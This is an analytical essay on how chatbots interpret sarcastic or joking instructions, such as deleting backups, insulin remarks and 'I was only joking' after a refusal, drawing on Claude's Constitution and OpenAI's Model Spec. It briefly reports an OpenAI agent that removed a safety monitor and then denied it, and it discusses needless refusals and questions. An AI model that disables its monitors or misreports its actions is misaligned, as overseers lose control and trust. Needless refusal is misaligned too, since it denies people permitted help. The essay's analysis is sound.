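*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's description of how its models should behave, says Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so giving one would be too literal. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed, so rewriting the argument would be too liberal. In the case of the user with the folder, deleting everything when asked to tidy up was too liberal, and deleting the backups because of a sarcastic remark would be too literal.

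Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. But they say Claude is annoying when it asks needless questions about simple tasks or judges a request harmful because of "superficial features".

OpenAI published a new version of its equivalent, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that models need to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns against reading instructions too literally or too freely. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in cases people didn't anticipate, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" takes the decision away from them. If a request is ambiguous, the model should try to cover the possible meanings,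 and ask or offer something safer when necessary.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* illustrates a misunderstood task with an example similar to the folder one, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI also asks for special care when a user may have made a mistake, such as forgetting a "not". A sarcastic instruction looks much the same to a chatbot, although the user left out the "not" on purpose.

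That version also covers one kind of playful pretence. When a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real, OpenAI recommends a hedged reply that keeps up the pretence, partly because the user may be a parent with a child listening.

These passages don't explain how to recognise a joke. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do when the decision is difficult. A harder example would be a user who is plainly annoyed about the lost folder but had mentioned an hour earlier that the backups were taking up too much space.

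OpenAI has also moved its rule about controlling side effects to a level where users can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although it made no practical difference according to an AI model he consulted. The change could matter when users joke, because somebody who writes "Stop fussing and obey my every whim, O mighty robot" probably hasn't given up any protection. The chatbot would have to decide whether the override was serious before considering the next order.

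Written rules are also an imperfect guide to behaviour. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 published statements about how models should behave. Other models judged the answers, and the study found gaps of up to 20%. Those models are now old, but Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its current models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec.

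### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Suppose the chatbot thinks there is a probability $p$ that the user really wants the backups gone. Carrying out a sincere order is worth 1, carrying out a joking one costs 50, and asking first costs 0.2 for the interruption. Doing nothing is worth 0. If users always answer the question truthfully, the two other choices are worth, on average,

$$\text{act: } p - 50(1-p) \qquad\qquad \text{ask: } p - 0.2$$

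Acting is better than asking only if $50(1-p)$ is less than 0.2, so $p$ must be above 0.996. Over 1,000 such orders, asking every time gives a total loss of 200, the same as four unwanted deletions. If more than four of the orders are jokes, the chatbot should ask. When $p$ is below 0.2, doing nothing is better than asking, because the order is so likely to be a joke that the question isn't worth the interruption.

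More generally, if acting on a joke costs $L$ and asking costs $a$, acting beats asking when

$$p > 1 - \frac{a}{L}$$

The value of a sincere order doesn't appear in this formula, because the chatbot carries out the order either way. The harm from a mistake matters a great deal, and it is smaller if the user can reverse what the chatbot did.

| What the chatbot would do | Cost if the order is a joke | Do nothing if $p$ is below | Act if $p$ is above |
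|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the backups permanently | 50 | 20% | 99.6% |
| Delete them, with a day's work to restore them | 5 | 20% | 96% |
| Move them to the bin, with some trouble to restore them | 0.5 | 20% | 60% |
| Move them to the bin, with one click to restore them | 0.1 | 9% | 9% |

The chatbot should ask when the probability falls between the two percentages. The last row has no such range, because asking would be more trouble than the mistake. The literal reading that Milli and Dragan favour is therefore a reasonable default for this kind of action.

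OpenAI's 2025 Spec has a good example of making an action easier to reverse. A user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails, and in the recommended reply, the assistant offers to archive them instead so that the user can recover them.

But people can only reverse something they know about. Somebody who was joking doesn't expect anything to have happened, and has no reason to look in the bin. Suppose that moving the backups there costs 0.5 when a joking user notices, but that one in ten doesn't notice until the computer has emptied the bin, which costs 50. The average cost is then

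$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 50 = 5.45$$

and the threshold for acting goes back up from 60% to 96%. The chatbot should therefore say immediately what it has moved and how to get it back.

Asking can fail as well, because a user may keep the joke going with "Yes, burn it all down!" If one in ten joking users does this and the chatbot takes it as permission, asking about the permanent deletion is worth

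$$p - 0.2 - 0.1 \times 50(1-p)$$

This is better than doing nothing only if $p$ is above about 87%, compared with 20% when everyone answers truthfully. Asking "Are you joking?" is likely to prompt another joke. A better question would be, "That would permanently delete the only copies of 340 files. Do you want me to do it?" The user may not have known this, and is less likely to say yes by accident.

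If a chatbot asks about everything, people will stop reading the questions. OpenAI's 2025 Spec warns that too many confirmations could train users to approve requests automatically. Each trivial question takes a few seconds to answer and also makes the important ones a little less effective.

A chatbot's probability estimates also may not be accurate enough for a threshold of 99.6%. If it estimates a 99.9% chance that an order is sincere, but such orders are sincere only 99% of the time, it will delete the backups without asking, which lowers the average result in this example from 0.79 to 0.49. Since models tend to be overconfident about their own work, a developer would be wise to require a question before every permanent deletion, unless the user has already clearly approved that specific deletion.

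### Exaggeration and cries for help

When someone mentions stopping insulin, the more harmful mistake is to assume that they are joking. Suppose that missing a sincere remark does 1,000 units of harm and an unnecessary question still does 0.2. If the question always prevented the harm, it would be worth asking whenever the chance of sincerity was above 1 in 5,000. If it helped only one person in ten, the threshold would be 1 in 500. These numbers are invented, but they show why a chatbot can have good reason to check even when somebody is almost certainly joking.

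Still, a model shouldn't respond to every grim exaggeration with a crisis line number. Someone who says another meeting will kill them is complaining about meetings. The insulin remark is different because it names a real medicine, a believable reason and something the person could do tonight. Details like these are probably a better guide to whether someone is serious than the verb. "I'll kill my brother" is usually not serious, but it becomes more worrying if the user adds when he gets home and what weapon they will have.

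Needless concern can also do harm if people respond by hiding how they feel. Askell and Carlsmith also worry that training Claude always to recommend professional help, even when this isn't in the person's interest, could teach it that it is the kind of entity that "cares more about covering myself" than about the person.

The chatbot can often give a reply that suits both readings. It could tell the insulin user that stopping can quickly become dangerous, offer to help find a cheaper supply, and ask whether they have enough for the week. Someone only complaining about prices would still find that useful. If the user had also asked for help with a spreadsheet, the chatbot should help with that too, since ignoring it would make the concern feel like a punishment for joking.

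A developer could test whether a chatbot recognises a sincere cry for help by placing the same remark in two different conversations, as in an irony test. "I'm so done with everything" might follow a last exam in one and a week without sleep in the other. People with relevant clinical experience should judge which replies are appropriate, and the developer should report separately how often the chatbot raised a needless alarm and how often it missed a sincere remark. Tests that count refusals don't measure this, because a chatbot can miss a cry for help and still answer the question that came with it.

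### "I was only joking"

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot how much of a medicine would poison a flatmate. The chatbot declines, and the person writes, "Relax, I'm joking. Just tell me."

This is weak evidence that they are joking, because a person who really wanted to poison a flatmate might write the same thing. Suppose that 5% of people who ask this question are serious. If serious and joking people are equally likely to insist that they were joking and ask again, the figure stays at 5%. But a joker has less reason to ask again, since the joke doesn't need a dose. If 60% of serious people and 20% of jokers do so, the chance that the person is serious rises to

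$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.6}{0.05 \times 0.6 + 0.95 \times 0.2} \approx 0.14$$

So the excuse would nearly triple the probability that the person is serious. The figures are made up, and the person could be asking for another reason, such as writing a crime novel. Still, someone who was only joking loses very little if the chatbot acknowledges the joke and leaves out the number.

An answer that gives a lethal dose is equally accurate whether or not the person who asked was joking, so the chatbot should judge separately whether the person means the request and how much harm the answer could do. Askell and Carlsmith apply this reasoning to an extreme case, help with making biological weapons. They want Claude to refuse even a user who probably has a legitimate reason, because the risk of helping the wrong person is too high. For less dangerous requests, the chatbot can give more weight to the user's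 likely intentions, but it shouldn't treat information as safer because the user's tone is light.

Separating the two judgements also helps with harmless requests. The chatbot can explain how to kill a Python process without assessing the user's intentions, because answering puts nobody in danger. It also has nothing to refuse when somebody makes a tasteless joke without asking for anything.

Pretence calls for the same separation. Suppose a user who claims to be emperor of the moon orders the chatbot to burn the imperial archives. The chatbot can describe the bonfire, but it shouldn't delete the user's documents if it has access to them. According to Mowshowitz, the new Model Spec requires a model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when there are signs that the task is only a simulation. He sensibly points out that the rule should cover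 all effects, not just side effects. In this example, deleting the documents would be a direct effect of following the user's order.

Excuses about joking also make real incidents hard to classify, because somebody who regrets an instruction has a reason to say afterwards that it was a joke, and a company whose agent did the damage has a reason to insist that the instruction was clear. A convincing report that an agent had acted on a joke would include the exact words, the conversation before them, a log of what the agent did, and preferably some sign of the joke from before anything went wrong. An agent's bad behaviour alone isn't enough. Constantin mentions an OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied it, but gives no sign that anyone had jokingly told it to.

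### When the exchange becomes training data

A developer may later train on these conversations. If the chatbot deletes the backups and the upset user just closes the window, the record contains an instruction, a matching action and no complaint. Software that treats the lack of a complaint as success would save this as a good example, and training on it would make the model more likely to carry out sarcastic orders.

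If the chatbot asks whether an instruction is serious before acting on it, and the user replies, "No! I was being sarcastic," the record contains a label from the user, who knows what they meant. The chatbot's question is also a good response for a model to imitate.

Labels collected by asking users whether they were serious will come mostly from doubtful cases, because those are the ones the chatbot asks about. The record will contain much less about orders that it confidently carried out or treated as jokes. A user whose sincere request got a joke in reply may give up. To find these mistakes, the developer could have the chatbot also ask about a small random sample of the orders it classifies with high confidence, before it does anything irreversible.

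Under the weights used earlier, deleting permanently without asking is justified only if no more than 0.4% of the orders are jokes. To show this by the same $3/n$ rule as in an audit of fine-tuning data, the developer would need about 750 confirmed orders in a row without a joke. Asking 750 questions adds up to 150 on the same scale, as much as three unwanted deletions. The result would apply only to similar situations, so 750 routine requests to free up disk space would be little evidence about orders that follow a disaster.

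For each exchange, the developer should keep the conversation, a record of the files before and after it, the chatbot's estimate of whether the order was sincere, and any question it asked with the user's reply. If the user says they were joking, it matters whether they said so before or after seeing the damage. Remarks about suicide or violence are especially private, so the developer should limit who can read them and keep them no longer than necessary.

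The record also needs separate entries for what the user meant and how harmful the request was. If a reviewer decides that the person who asked about poisoning a flatmate was joking and marks the refusal as a mistake, training on that correction would teach the model to state a lethal dose to anybody who claims to be joking. If another reviewer marks "I'll kill my brother" as harmful because of the verb, the model may learn to refuse requests that contain the word "kill". *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* cites work by Xue and colleagues that analyses the triggers for needless refusals as cues that models learn during safety training. With separate entries, the first reviewer could record that the user was joking and that the request should still be refused, while the second could note the violent phrase without marking the request as harmful.
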